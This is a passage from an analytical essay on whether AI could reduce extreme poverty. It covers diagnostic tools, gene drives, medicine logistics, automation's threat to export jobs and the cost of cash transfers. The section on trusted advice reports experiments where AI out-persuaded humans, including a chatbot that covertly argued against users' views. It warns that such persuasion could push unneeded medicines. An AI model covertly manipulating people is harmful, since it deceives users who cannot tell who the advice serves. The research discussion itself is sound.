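Language models learn mostly from English text, and many African languages have little written material. Newer models have narrowed the gap between these languages and English. In tests that OpenAI published in 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 27% of school science questions correctly in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, and 80% in English. GPT-4o answered 66% correctly in Yoruba and 95% in English. But these were multiple-choice questions in standard Yoruba, which are much easier for a model than a worried parent's voice note in a local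 dialect.

AI tools can have similar trouble with medical images. Kamulegeya and colleagues tested a skin app on 123 images of dark skin from a Ugandan telehealth service. The developers had reported about 70% accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients. On the Ugandan images, the app included the right diagnosis among its top five guesses only 17% of the time. It got none of the fungal infections right, the most common condition in the sample.

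Today's models are much newer than that app but still have the same problem. *Under Development* reports that models from 2025 scored below 20% on a new set of West African cases of neglected diseases, including leprosy and Buruli ulcer, an infection that destroys skin. These diseases mostly affect poor people and so are rare in the data the models learn from.

The evidence is more hopeful for tuberculosis, although *Under Development* mentions a tool that had passed tests elsewhere but flagged only about 25% of the abnormal chest X-rays in a South African screening study. Part of the difficulty is that such tools give each X-ray a score. Someone has to decide how high a score should trigger further tests, and a cut-off that works in one country can miss most cases in another.

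Fehr and colleagues (2021) used one of these tools, CAD4TB, to screen 9,914 people in rural South Africa, and chose a low cut-off after a pilot. The tool's fifth version found as many cases of tuberculosis as a radiologist but raised more false alarms. The sixth version matched the radiologist on both counts. So local testing and a better model can fix this kind of failure, at least where someone has collected local data for testing. Most of the people with tuberculosis in the study had no symptoms and would not have gone to a clinic on their own. The researchers found them by taking the X-ray machine to the villages and inviting people to be screened.

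### Who took part, and what researchers measured

Each of the main field studies tells us something different about whether AI helps poor people:

| Tool | Study | Main thing measured | Result | Were the poorest included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | Randomised, 9,691 patients | Health after 14 days | No clear change | Probably few |
| Monsoon forecasts, India | 38 million farmers, randomised in one state | Accuracy so far | Predicted the 2025 dry spell | Some, if they farmed and had a phone |
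| Copilot, Nigeria | Randomised, six weeks | Test scores | English up 0.23 standard deviations | Probably few |
| Business adviser, Kenya | Randomised, 640 entrepreneurs | Revenue and profit | No average change | Probably few |
| Chatbot with cash, Rwanda | Pilot, 832 people | Use | About one message a week | Yes |

The only study here aimed at people in extreme poverty has not yet measured whether they benefited. The one that measured health took place in city clinics with computers, trained staff and medicines. Neither study tested whether a chatbot would improve the health of the rural poor.

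A villager with no clinic nearby might gain far more from basic medical advice than a Penda patient does from a second opinion, but may have no way to get the medicine the chatbot recommends. A trial could show fairly cheaply whether such advice leads to treatment for diarrhoea, by giving some rural families a voice service in their own language and checking whether more of their sick children get ORS than in families without it.

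## Could more advanced AI remove the barriers itself?

Most of the AI tools that poor people have tried so far give advice that someone still has to act on. Forecasts of transformative AI often assume that later systems will do much more, such as run supply chains, build clinics or invent treatments that are easier to deliver. If they did, the barriers that held back ORS would be gone, so its history would be a poor guide.

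Amodei writes that distributing health measures is the part of economic development he is perhaps most optimistic about. He notes that top-down campaigns eradicated smallpox and have nearly eradicated polio and Guinea worm, and he expects AI to plan such campaigns better than people do. But the last cases of a disease can be hard to prevent. In 1988 WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio by 2000, and they are still trying, mainly in places where fighting or distrust keeps vaccinators away from children.

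### Treatments that ask less of the patient

A parent has to give ORS again at every bout of diarrhoea. Amodei notes that malaria treatment also has to be repeated. Today's malaria vaccines need four doses, and he says that a vaccine needing only one would make delivery much simpler.

Medicines can improve in the same way. Patients with sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal if untreated, used to need days of infusions, and later ten days of tablets. DNDi, a non-profit that develops drugs for neglected diseases, has helped create a single-dose treatment.

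Fewer doses do not guarantee wide use, however. The HIV drug lenacapavir needs only two injections a year, but by March 2026 it had reached very few people in Africa. Biologics, which are medicines made with living cells, such as long-lasting antibodies, may face the same problem. Spending on them for neglected diseases more than doubled in the three years to 2022, but nobody has yet shown that health systems in poor places can distribute them at scale (Policy Cures Research, *2023 Neglected Disease G-FINDER report executive summary*, 2024).

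A one-dose product against diarrhoea is hard to make because many germs cause it, and the rotavirus vaccine protects against only one of them. If AI helped researchers design a vaccine against all the main causes, health workers could give it at vaccination visits that most children already attend. That might save more lives than another campaign for ORS.

### Mosquitoes that stop carrying malaria

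Amodei also suggests changing mosquitoes instead of treating patients. This worked against dengue in a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, where researchers released mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that makes it harder for them to pass on the virus. Dengue fell by 77%, and families did not have to do anything.

The most ambitious idea for fighting malaria is a gene drive. A mosquito normally passes on each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome in the cells that make eggs and sperm, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Some drives are designed to reduce the number of mosquitoes, and others to stop them carrying the parasite.

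A gene drive can spread fast. Suppose a perfect drive makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in a population that mates at random. Each generation squares the share of copies without the drive, so that share falls from 99% to 98%, then 96%, then 92%, and is below 1% after nine generations. Malaria mosquitoes have roughly ten generations a year, so this could take about a year in one place. It would take longer in practice, because real drives are imperfect, mosquitoes can become resistant to the drive, and mosquitoes from distant villages rarely mate with each other.

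Nobody has released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild. The research consortium Target Malaria says it hopes to start field trials in an African country by 2030 (*Common questions about gene drive, answered*, 2026).

Target Malaria's experience in Burkina Faso shows what can go wrong. Its team had worked there since 2012. By July 2025, according to Target Malaria (2025), it had approval from the biosafety agency, the environment agency and an ethics committee, and agreement from the villages at its field sites. On 11 August it released male mosquitoes, about 16,000 according to *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). These mosquitoes had no gene drive, only a modification that made nearly all their offspring male. A week later the authorities told the team to stop work, and on 22 August the government ended the project. *Burkina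 Faso ends flagship malaria project* (APA News, 2025) reports that officials sealed the laboratories and planned to destroy the remaining samples.

Other projects are at earlier stages:

- **Tanzania:** *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania*, a paper published in January 2026, describes local mosquitoes modified to block malaria parasites taken from infected children. The modification spreads as a drive only with help from a second strain. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes a plan to test the malaria-blocking trait without the drive first, perhaps from early 2027, so that it would die out if something went wrong.
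- **Uganda:** Target Malaria is working with regulators and communities but has no releases planned, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*.
- **Equatorial Guinea:** The government has a partnership with the University of California. UC Davis Vector Genetics Lab's *Launching a New Field Site* (2026) describes a first visit to the island of Annobón in March, when researchers collected mosquitoes.
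- **Djibouti:** LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announced a three-year study in October 2026. It targets an invasive species that spreads malaria.

There are good reasons to be careful. Think Global Health raises the possibility that the mosquitoes will cross into countries that never agreed to them, or that other species will keep spreading malaria. Much of the research has focused on one species, although several carry malaria in Africa. But delay is harmful too, since malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024.

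A family can't opt out of a gene drive the way it can refuse a vaccine, so a gene drive avoids the demand-side barrier. But it moves the choice from families to governments, which may make adoption harder. Amodei himself observes that individuals usually accept new technology eventually, and that the technologies society holds back, such as nuclear power, tend to be those subject to collective political decisions.

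AI could help design gene drives for more species and predict their ecological effects. But it would not have saved the project in Burkina Faso, which already had its mosquitoes and permits. Rosen (2026) argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people have to be "brave enough to use it", in which case better technology would not remove the main barrier.

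### Advice that people trust

Many treatments will still need a family's cooperation. Optimists hope AI could offer patient, trusted advice in any language, and AI is already very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

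AI also seems to persuade better when it is open about its aim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that spent eight weeks covertly arguing against users' views on an economic policy. It moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A health ministry would therefore have little reason to hide its chatbot's purpose.

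Neither experiment tested whether a parent would give a sick child an unfamiliar medicine. People can also agree with advice without acting on it, like the Indian providers who knew about ORS but did not give it.

Trust is a harder problem, because a system that can persuade a mother to use ORS could also persuade her to buy an unnecessary antibiotic, and she may not know who is paying for the advice. Amodei thinks it would be wrong to coerce people who reject useful technology, and hopes AI can improve their understanding of science instead. But explanation is hard to distinguish from pressure when the adviser is unusually persuasive and the listener has little schooling. At a minimum, people should know who runs the service and be able to refuse its advice without losing care.

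### Supplies, drones and robots

AI has already improved deliveries in Sierra Leone, where the government uses machine learning to decide how much of each medicine to send to each clinic. Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming Health Care Logistics With Low-Cost AI* explains that some clinics had too much medicine while others ran out.

The clinics with the worst shortages often keep the worst records, so a simple model would favour clinics that were already doing well. The researchers' model learns general patterns, such as seasonal demand, from clinics with good records and applies them elsewhere. It also estimates each clinic's needs from the number of women and children living nearby.

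The government first introduced the system in five districts. *Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026) compares the change in medicine use there with the change in a weighted mix of other districts that had followed similar trends. It estimates that use of the medicines the system allocated rose by 19%, and by 32% at clinics serving poorer and more remote people. The system now runs nationwide and costs $30 a month in server fees.

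This is an impressive result for so little money, though medicine use is only a rough measure of whether sick people got the right treatment. The comparison could also be misleading if something else changed in the five districts at the same time. The system only distributes the medicines the country has, so it cannot make up for a national shortage.

In *Behind the Paper*, one of the researchers writes that deploying the system was harder than designing it. Officials worried about losing their jobs, so the team trained them in person and let them overrule the system's recommendations. Field visits also showed that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, a problem that better forecasting cannot fix. A similar system might achieve much less in India, where stock-outs explained little of the shortfall in ORS prescribing.

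Drones are most useful for things that are urgent or spoil quickly. They have carried blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016, often arriving more than an hour faster than road delivery. But ORS packets keep for years and families can store them at home, so a monthly motorbike delivery would work nearly as well as a drone.

Robots might eventually do the work of scarce surgeons and nurses, which would help far more than delivering packets. In the Bauchi trial, recruiting, training and running the delivery campaign cost about $0.35 per child. Robots would struggle to deliver packets for less on rough tracks, and parents may be more willing to listen to a neighbour than to a robot.

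### How cheap could delivery become?

AI could probably save more on office work. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's technical help, coordination and overheads make up 56% of the Bauchi budget. The table shows how the cost per death averted would change if AI took over some of this work for almost nothing:

| What changes | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,079 |
| AI does half of the coordination and overhead work | About $1,500 |
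| AI does all of it | About $910 |
| AI does all of it and the packs are free | About $270 |

The last two rows are optimistic, because coordination includes supervising people in the field and negotiating with officials. But they show that AI could make health programmes several times cheaper. A small budget would then save many more lives, but someone would still have to provide it. Even in the last case, the campaign would cost about $530,000.

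### Who would pay for new medicines?

The easier treatments described above do not exist for most diseases of poverty. Companies do little research on these diseases because they can earn little from treating them.

The Center for Global Development (2026) finds that cancer and Alzheimer's disease get many times more research money per year of healthy life lost than diseases of poverty. It also says that once a drug works, donors are tempted to bargain down its price, which helps patients today but gives companies less reason to develop the next one. DNDi lists Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca and Sanofi among the companies that have partly or completely stopped research on drugs for infectious diseases.

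AI could help by making research cheaper. Suppose a drug costs $500 million to develop and would earn only $50 million from poor countries. If AI halved the development cost, a company would still lose $200 million. AI would have to cut the cost by more than 90% for the drug to be profitable. But halving the cost would let a donor with $500 million pay for two such drugs instead of one.

Cheaper research therefore helps most where somebody already wants to pay for it. *Harnessing AI & new technologies for pharmaceutical R&D* describes how DNDi uses AI for drug discovery and partners with AI companies, including DeepMind. Donors can also promise in advance to buy a successful product, which gives companies a market they would otherwise lack. But after discovering a drug, researchers still have to test it on patients and satisfy regulators, and those steps may not become cheaper as quickly.

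### Better government, or stronger rulers?

AI could also help governments serve people they now leave out. Amodei imagines a system that helps each person claim everything the law entitles them to. Tax offices could use AI to find evasion, and health ministries to detect theft of medicines.

Two large trials of fingerprint checks in India show why the government's aims matter. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that in Andhra Pradesh, biometric payment cards made welfare payments faster and reduced theft without denying people access. In Jharkhand, stricter checks on food rations saved the government money, partly by denying food to people who were entitled to it. AI could make such checks more accurate, but officials would still choose how much proof to demand and how to handle the system's mistakes.

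Rethink Priorities expects AI to help most with problems caused by a lack of information and with biological problems such as disease and poor crops. It is much less hopeful about weak infrastructure and bad government. It thinks AI could improve tax collection, procurement and health records where institutions already work fairly well, but could make rulers less accountable where they mainly enrich themselves.

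Rulers often provide schools and clinics partly because they need productive workers and public support. AI makes surveillance and propaganda cheaper, so a government could stay in power without providing much. Automation could also reduce its need for healthy, educated workers. Demand for the minerals used in AI hardware could give it income that does not depend on its citizens, and skilled people might leave as politics got worse.

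Each step is plausible, but the argument is a forecast, not a measurement of AI's effects. The Democratic Republic of Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply but remains one of the poorest countries, which shows that mineral wealth can fail to help the poor. This example does not show how much worse AI would make things. AI might also help citizens expose corruption or organise against a bad government. Amodei hopes it will, but he sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour democracy and peace by default.

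The danger is especially relevant to extreme poverty because several of the countries with the most extremely poor people have had recent wars or authoritarian governments. Rethink Priorities recommends that funders look for evidence of political will before paying for AI tools meant to improve government. This would avoid some harm, but it could also steer money away from the people with the worst rulers.

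### Would useful AI bring its own complements?

Many uses of AI depend on things such as electricity, phones and working clinics. An optimist might reply that if AI is valuable enough, investors and governments will supply them.

Deena Mousa, who writes the blog Under Development, disagrees. She argues that poor countries often lack several complements at once, so supplying one achieves little and no investor has a reason to supply the first. She also points out that some 600 million Africans still lack electricity, 140 years after it became useful.

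A simple example illustrates her first point. Suppose a patient gets treated only if a clinic has power, staff and medicine, and each is available 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three are available at once 34% of the time. Making the power perfectly reliable raises this only to 49%, while making all three perfectly reliable raises it to 100%.

The electricity example is less decisive. About half of the people in Sub-Saharan Africa now have power, up from roughly a quarter in 2000, though population growth has kept the number without it high. The Kenyan experiment also suggested that electricity, however useful in general, may not be worth its cost to families who cannot afford appliances. Mobile phones, by contrast, did lead to some of the services they needed, such as kiosks that charge phones and sell call credit. These services were cheap, and local people could profit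 from providing them.

So a useful technology attracts complements when its users can pay for them or someone else will. This supports Mousa's conclusion about the poorest people, who have the least to spend.

Her reply is weaker if AI also does the building. AI systems could design a small solar grid, robots could install it, and other systems could maintain it and run the clinic it powers. Because AI could supply several complements at once, no investor would have to go first. Connections in the Kenyan experiment would have to become about 80% cheaper before their value to the families matched their cost. That seems possible with very advanced robots.

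But somebody would have to send the robots, pay for materials and get permission to use the land. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, but hundreds of millions of Africans still have no electricity. AI that can build almost anything would remove many technical excuses for leaving villages without power. Its owners might still prefer to build data centres or houses for people who can pay more.

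### Which barriers would remain?

The barriers differ in how much AI could do about them:

| Barrier | AI's likely effect | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of medical knowledge or advice in the local language | Could remove it | Provide a phone or another way to use the service |
| Scientific difficulty of making better vaccines and drugs | Could remove much of it | Fund the research, test the products and approve them |
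| Repeated effort by families | Could lower it with one-dose products | Deliver the dose and accept it |
| Health workers' habits and beliefs | Could lower it | Act on the advice |
| Stock-outs, staff shortages and high costs | Could lower them | Buy supplies and keep clinics open |
| Lack of funding or political priority | Depends on a decision | Choose to spend money on poor people |
| Consent to gene drives | Depends on a decision | Agree within and between countries |
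| Predatory government | Depends on a decision, and AI could make it worse | Hold rulers to account |

Letting AI take over the decisions in the last three rows would raise a different problem. Amodei imagines "AI finance ministers", but he doubts that governments will or should hand economic policy to an AI system, and he wants to respect poor countries' right to govern themselves.

Lack of knowledge is the barrier to ORS use that AI could remove most easily, but it explains little of the shortfall. A new vaccine against diarrhoea could make a much bigger difference, but someone would have to pay to develop and deliver it.

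## Would AI raise the incomes of the poorest, or would money have to be sent to them?

With more money, families could get past some of these barriers without waiting for a donor, for example by buying a packet of oral rehydration salts, a phone or a bus ticket to a clinic. AI might raise what poor people earn. If it didn't, somebody would have to send them the money.

### How countries have escaped poverty

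Most of the countries famous for escaping poverty began with factories that made simple goods for richer countries. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that nearly all of them started with textiles and clothing, which need many workers and fairly simple machines. A factory could pay very little by rich-country standards and still attract people whose alternative was subsistence farming. Countries then moved on to more complicated products. Those that started later could import money and know-how, so China caught up faster than South Korea, and South Korea faster than Japan. Bangladesh's clothing factories now employ about four million people and earn more than four-fifths of the country's export income.

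Even in China, factories were only part of the reason poverty fell. Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen calculated in 2007 that about half of the fall in Chinese poverty between 1981 and 2001 came in the first few years, when the government was breaking up collective farms and paying farmers more for their crops.

A factory job may also do little for the person who takes it. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon studied almost 1,000 applicants for jobs at five Ethiopian firms. They randomly chose some to get a job, some to get about $300 and a few days of business training, and some to get neither. Most of those who got jobs quit within months. A year later they earned no more than those who got neither, and they had more health problems. Those who got the money and training earned about a third more, although the difference had nearly vanished after five years. Such factories can still help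 a country by earning money for imports and training managers.

Some countries have exported services instead. The World Bank reports that call centres and similar businesses employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. Few of these workers were ever extremely poor, since the jobs require good English and some education. But their spending and taxes reach other people.

Growing through manufacturing was already getting harder for poor countries before today's AI. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) cites the economist Dani Rodrik's evidence that globalisation and labour-saving technology have caused countries to lose industry in recent decades. Many poor countries now move into services before they have built much industry.

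### How automation could close the path

Rich countries buy clothes from Bangladesh because labour there is cheap. The Argument points out that shoppers don't choose socks out of attachment to the person who made them, so if a robot closer to home could sew clothes for less, rich countries would have little reason to keep buying from Bangladesh.

It also predicts that migration would fall. The best argument for admitting foreign workers is that rich economies need them, and that argument would weaken if machines did the work. Migrants sent about $685 billion home to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, several times what those countries received in aid. The very poorest families rarely have a relative in a rich country, but some of this money reaches them when their neighbours spend it.

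Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain how a whole country could become poorer through a fall in its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. In their model, a poor country owns no capital and exports goods made entirely by labour. Rich countries combine these goods with machines to make what everyone consumes. If machines take over more tasks, the world produces more but labour gets a smaller share, and wages rise or fall depending on which effect is bigger.

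For example, suppose that labour's share of output falls from 60% to 50%. If the world has two units of capital for each worker, output rises by 7% and wages fall by 11%. If it has ten units, output rises by 26% and wages rise by 5%, because workers are scarcer relative to capital and so freeing up their time is worth more. A small fall in labour's share lowers wages whenever capital per worker is below e^(1/(1−α)), where α is capital's share of output. When capital's share is 40%, this threshold is about 5.3. The units are arbitrary, so data on capital per worker can't show which side of the threshold the real world is on.

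If wages fall, a country that depends on exporting labour becomes poorer even though the world is richer. A government can tax the winners in its own country to compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz note that no global system exists to do this between countries. Bangladeshi garment workers therefore have no claim on the gains of people who own robots in America.

Workers could do better in the long run. When machines become more profitable, their owners build more of them, which can raise the demand for workers again. In the version of the model with only capital and labour, workers generally end up better off. But if land or natural resources are also scarce, their owners can take all the gains, and workers can lose permanently. And if a machine could do everything a worker does, employers would pay the worker no more than the machine costs.

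Korinek and Stiglitz show only that this could happen, and the evidence so far is mixed. They cite Marius Faber's finding that American robots reduced employment in the parts of Mexico most exposed to competition from them. According to the World Bank, one large freelancing platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in work that AI does well. But some studies suggest that AI increases outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive, and others find no effect.

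Clothing has been hard to automate because cloth stretches and folds. Automation has had setbacks even in shoemaking. Adidas opened two highly automated factories in Germany and the United States, then announced in 2019 that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Better robots could change this, so a country that wants to build a clothing industry over the next twenty years is betting that they won't arrive too soon.

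### What poor countries could gain

The machines that threaten export jobs would also make many goods cheaper. A farmer whose country exports no clothes would lose little and could pay less for tools, phones and solar panels. But poor families spend much of their money on food, and cheaper food helps only those who buy more of it than they sell. A country also has to export something to pay for its imports, even cheap ones.

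AI could also make expertise cheaper. The World Bank argues that AI is most valuable where skilled people are scarce, because it lets less qualified workers do more advanced tasks. For instance, a nurse could screen medical images that now wait for a specialist. The Argument, though pessimistic, says cheap AI tools might also let poor countries build industries that sell to their own people and rely less on exports.

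Some countries could sell more minerals. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, replacing workers with machines raises the income of whoever owns natural resources, at least at first. But AI might also help factories use fewer materials, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals. Mining employs few people, so families in a mining region would depend on their government to share the income.

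### How unequal would the gains be?

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of world trade and investment to estimate how much AI would raise output. It starts from an assumed increase in American productivity and scales it for other countries by the product of two measures. "Exposure" is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect, which is about 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. "Preparedness" is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

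The World Bank bases its estimates on current trends in AI use and today's mix of jobs. Its figures on jobs come from *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

| Estimate | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output after ten years, high case (Cerutti and colleagues) | 5.4% (United States) | 2.7% (low-income) |
| Extra output after ten years, low case (Cerutti and colleagues) | 1.8% (United States) | 0.9% (low-income) |
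| Yearly growth in the 2020s, most optimistic case (World Bank) | From 1.2% to 3.6% (advanced) | From 4.1% to 4.9% (developing) |
| Jobs that generative AI could automate (World Bank) | 14.2% (high-income) | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) |
| Jobs in which AI could make workers more productive (World Bank) | 18.7% (high-income) | 16.2% (low- and middle-income) |

Even in the high case, someone in extreme poverty living on $2.50 a day would have only about 7 cents a day more after ten years if their consumption rose in line with output.

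In the World Bank's optimistic case, developing countries' economies still grow faster than rich ones, but the difference in annual growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. That may be too little for countries with fast-growing populations to catch up in output per person. If a country's output grew by 4.9% a year and its population by 2.5%, its output per person would grow by only about 2.4%, and it would fall further behind rich countries.

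About two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains arises because rich countries use AI more than poor ones. Two in three people use AI tools in some high-income countries, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*. Wider use in poor countries would therefore narrow the gap. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) expect the divergence between Asian countries to be temporary, though possibly long-lasting, because less prepared countries will also adopt AI, but later.

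But wider use of AI would not close the gap completely. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) explains that most of the gains arise in knowledge-based services, such as finance and software, and poor countries have few of these. When Cerutti and colleagues assumed that poorer countries became much better prepared to use AI, rich countries still gained more.

These estimates are less certain than their decimal places make them look. Kose and Stamm (2026), in *Global Economic Prospects*, note that most studies of AI and growth cover the United States and other advanced economies. Cerutti and colleagues leave out unemployment and inequality within countries.

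More importantly, none of these estimates is about transformative AI. The high case assumes that AI raises American productivity by only 4.3% over ten years, so much more capable AI could have far larger effects everywhere. Low-income countries score low on exposure because so much of their work is manual, but capable robots would expose that work too, which could bring larger gains and larger losses.

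### Why farmers are mostly bystanders

About 57% of workers in low-income countries work in farming. Software that writes reports or answers customers cannot replace them, but it also does little of their work for them.

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses Anthropic's index of Claude use to estimate how much working time AI saves and what that time would have cost. The worldwide total is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of output. In developing economies, nearly all of the value comes from a small group of professional occupations. The index misses farmers who get help from AI in other ways, but including them would be unlikely to reverse this pattern.

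A World Bank survey of businesses in six developing countries found that about a fifth of small firms had recently used a chatbot. But the survey covered only formally registered firms with at least five workers, and more than half of all workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves.

Forecasts are an exception because they can help farmers directly. The World Bank cites savings of up to $560 per farmer from forecasts in the Indian state of Telangana, though that is the best result for one group rather than the average.

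Farmers would also suffer if garment and call-centre workers lost their jobs to AI, because those workers would send less money to relatives in the countryside, and some would go home and compete for work there. The UN's labour agency, the ILO, warns in a study with the World Bank that generative AI could disrupt many developing countries before it benefits them.

### Owning the machines

An economy's income goes partly to people who work and partly to people who own things, such as machines, land and companies. As machines do more of the work, more of the income goes to owners. A country might produce $100 billion a year and pay $60 billion of it to workers. If AI doubled output to $200 billion but cut workers' share from 60% to 20%, workers would get $40 billion, a third less than before.

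Che and colleagues expect this shift to favour older households with savings over younger people who live on wages. The extreme poor are in a worse position than either, because most own almost nothing except their ability to work. The companies whose value would rise the most are mainly in the United States and China, so an African government could not easily tax them.

Land is a partial exception, because many poor farmers have a small plot, and land could become more valuable if other goods became cheap to make. But many of these farmers have no legal title, and a higher price would give investors and officials a stronger reason to take their land.

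If the poorest own little and their labour loses value, growth will not reach them through markets, as it did for most of the people who have escaped extreme poverty so far. Someone would have to give them assets or money.

### What would it cost to end extreme poverty with cash?

Estimates of how much money would have to be sent usually start with the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people's consumption falls short of the poverty line. Someone who lives on $2 a day is $1 short of the $3 line. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) puts the worldwide gap at only 0.08% of the world's output in 2023, using the older line of $2.15 a day at 2017 prices.

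Filling the gap would cost that little only if governments knew exactly how much each person was short. Household surveys typically cover between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 people, so governments have to guess about everyone else. Suppose five villagers live on $1, $2, $2.50, $4 and $5 a day. Together, the three poorest are $3.50 a day short of the $3 line. If the government doesn't know who lives on what, it has to give all five $2 a day to be sure the poorest reaches the line. That costs $10 a day, nearly three times the gap.

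Many programmes look at things that are easier to check than consumption, such as what a house is built of. Asking people what they consume would be expensive and would give everyone a reason to understate it.

Sahoo and colleagues tried to find the cheapest way to do this, using surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's extreme poor live. For each country, they trained a statistical model to estimate the range of living standards among households with the same visible characteristics. They then calculated how much to give each type of household so that a given budget would leave the smallest poverty gap. They left out characteristics that are hard to verify, such as income, or politically sensitive, such as ethnicity.

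Reducing extreme poverty to 1% of the population in each country would cost $170 billion a year. The table compares this with other ways of sending the money:

| How the money is shared out in the 23 countries | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of everyone's consumption | $31 billion |
| Amounts that vary with visible characteristics | $170 billion |
| The same amount for every eligible person in a country | $243 billion |
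| $2.15 a day for everyone, rich or poor | About $900 billion |

Not knowing exactly who is poor therefore makes the task 5.5 times as expensive, but paying people based on good guesses about who is poor is still far cheaper than paying everyone. Using the newer $3 poverty line raises the cost from $170 billion to $268 billion.

Applied to the whole world, the method gives a cost of $318 billion a year for the older poverty line, or about 0.3% of world output. Scaled up to the $3 line, the cost is roughly $500 billion a year, or nearly 0.5%. Even then, about 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, would still be in extreme poverty. They are the most expensive to reach because they look much like their better-off neighbours in the data.

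The estimate leaves out some costs and benefits. Registering a household typically costs $1 to $3, and payment companies often charge 1% to 3% of the amount sent. At these rates, nearly all of the budget would reach families, whereas ORS and zinc made up less than a third of the delivery budget in Bauchi. Countries without identity or payment systems would have to build them first. Sahoo and colleagues also assume that the transfers add to existing programmes rather than replace them.

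Most of the money would have to come from abroad. In the average country studied, the payments would equal 11% of national output, more than twice the aid it received in 2023. So much foreign money could push up the value of the local currency, which would make the country's exports more expensive. Sahoo and colleagues cite an estimate that trading currency worth 1% of national output moves the exchange rate by about 1.5%. Transfers could therefore hurt the kind of export factories that have helped other countries escape poverty, although this would matter less if automation had already closed them.

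### Finding poor people by phone

AI can help governments work out who is poor. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send money to poor people but had no register of who they were. It adapted technology designed for targeting online adverts, using satellite images to find the places that looked least developed and phone company records to find customers who kept low balances (Bjorkegren and Blumenstock, 2023, in *Technology for Development*).

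The researchers who designed the system surveyed about 10,000 phone users on how they lived, then trained a model to recognise how the poorest used their phones. The government could then choose recipients in the poorest districts and pay them by phone, without anyone visiting.

Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than choosing recipients by district alone. It left out 9% to 35% more than a full household register would have, but Togo had no such register. They estimated that the method still missed roughly half of the people it was meant to reach, which is a reasonable result in an emergency but a poor one for a permanent system.

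Some of these errors would persist with a better model. Many people in low-income countries own no mobile phone, and they are probably poorer than those who do. People also change their behaviour once they know the rules. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock describe an experiment in Kenya in which people adjusted how they used their smartphones to qualify for payments. An algorithm designed to account for this did better, but it would be harder to explain to someone who was refused payment.

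Targeting matters least in the poorest places. In Malawi, so many people are poor that giving everyone the same amount would cost little more than the best targeted scheme. A donor there could pay everyone instead of using an algorithm to choose recipients.

### What people do with the money

Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro studied an early GiveDirectly programme in Kenya. Families that received money spent about 23% more each month than those that did not, but no more on alcohol or tobacco. David Evans and Anna Popova reviewed 19 studies of cash programmes across many countries and also found no increase in spending on alcohol or tobacco. Sahoo and colleagues mention two other reviews, which found that people who receive cash tend to work more.

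Shops might also raise their prices, so the money would buy less. Dennis Egger and colleagues tested this in 653 Kenyan villages, where GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. In the areas that got the most, a year's payments were worth over 15% of the local economy, but prices rose by only about 0.1% on average. Families that got no money also spent more, because their neighbours bought from them and hired them. Each dollar sent increased the local economy by about $2.50.

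Businesses in these villages could serve more customers without raising prices because they had spare capacity, which businesses elsewhere may lack. Deon Filmer and colleagues found that a government cash programme in the Philippines raised the price of fresh foods such as eggs in villages where many families received it. Young children in families that did not receive it became more likely to be stunted. Paying everyone, or nearly everyone, in a remote village would avoid leaving out such families but could raise prices further.

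Michael Walker and colleagues returned to the Kenyan villages and collected records of more than 100,000 births. They reported in 2025 that the $1,000 payments had cut deaths before the age of one by 48% and before the age of five by 45%. The money helped most when it arrived around the time of a birth, and more mothers gave birth in hospital. Death rates largely returned to their earlier level after the payments ended.

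Ordinary government programmes seem to do much less. Aaron Richterman and colleagues compared 37 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2019, and linked cash programmes to an 8% lower risk of death for children under five. Many of these programmes paid far less than $1,000 and covered only some families, which would explain part of the difference. Governments that started them may also have been improving health in other ways, so the true effect could be smaller than 8%. A typical national scheme would probably achieve a reduction closer to 8% than to 48%.

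### What cash cannot buy

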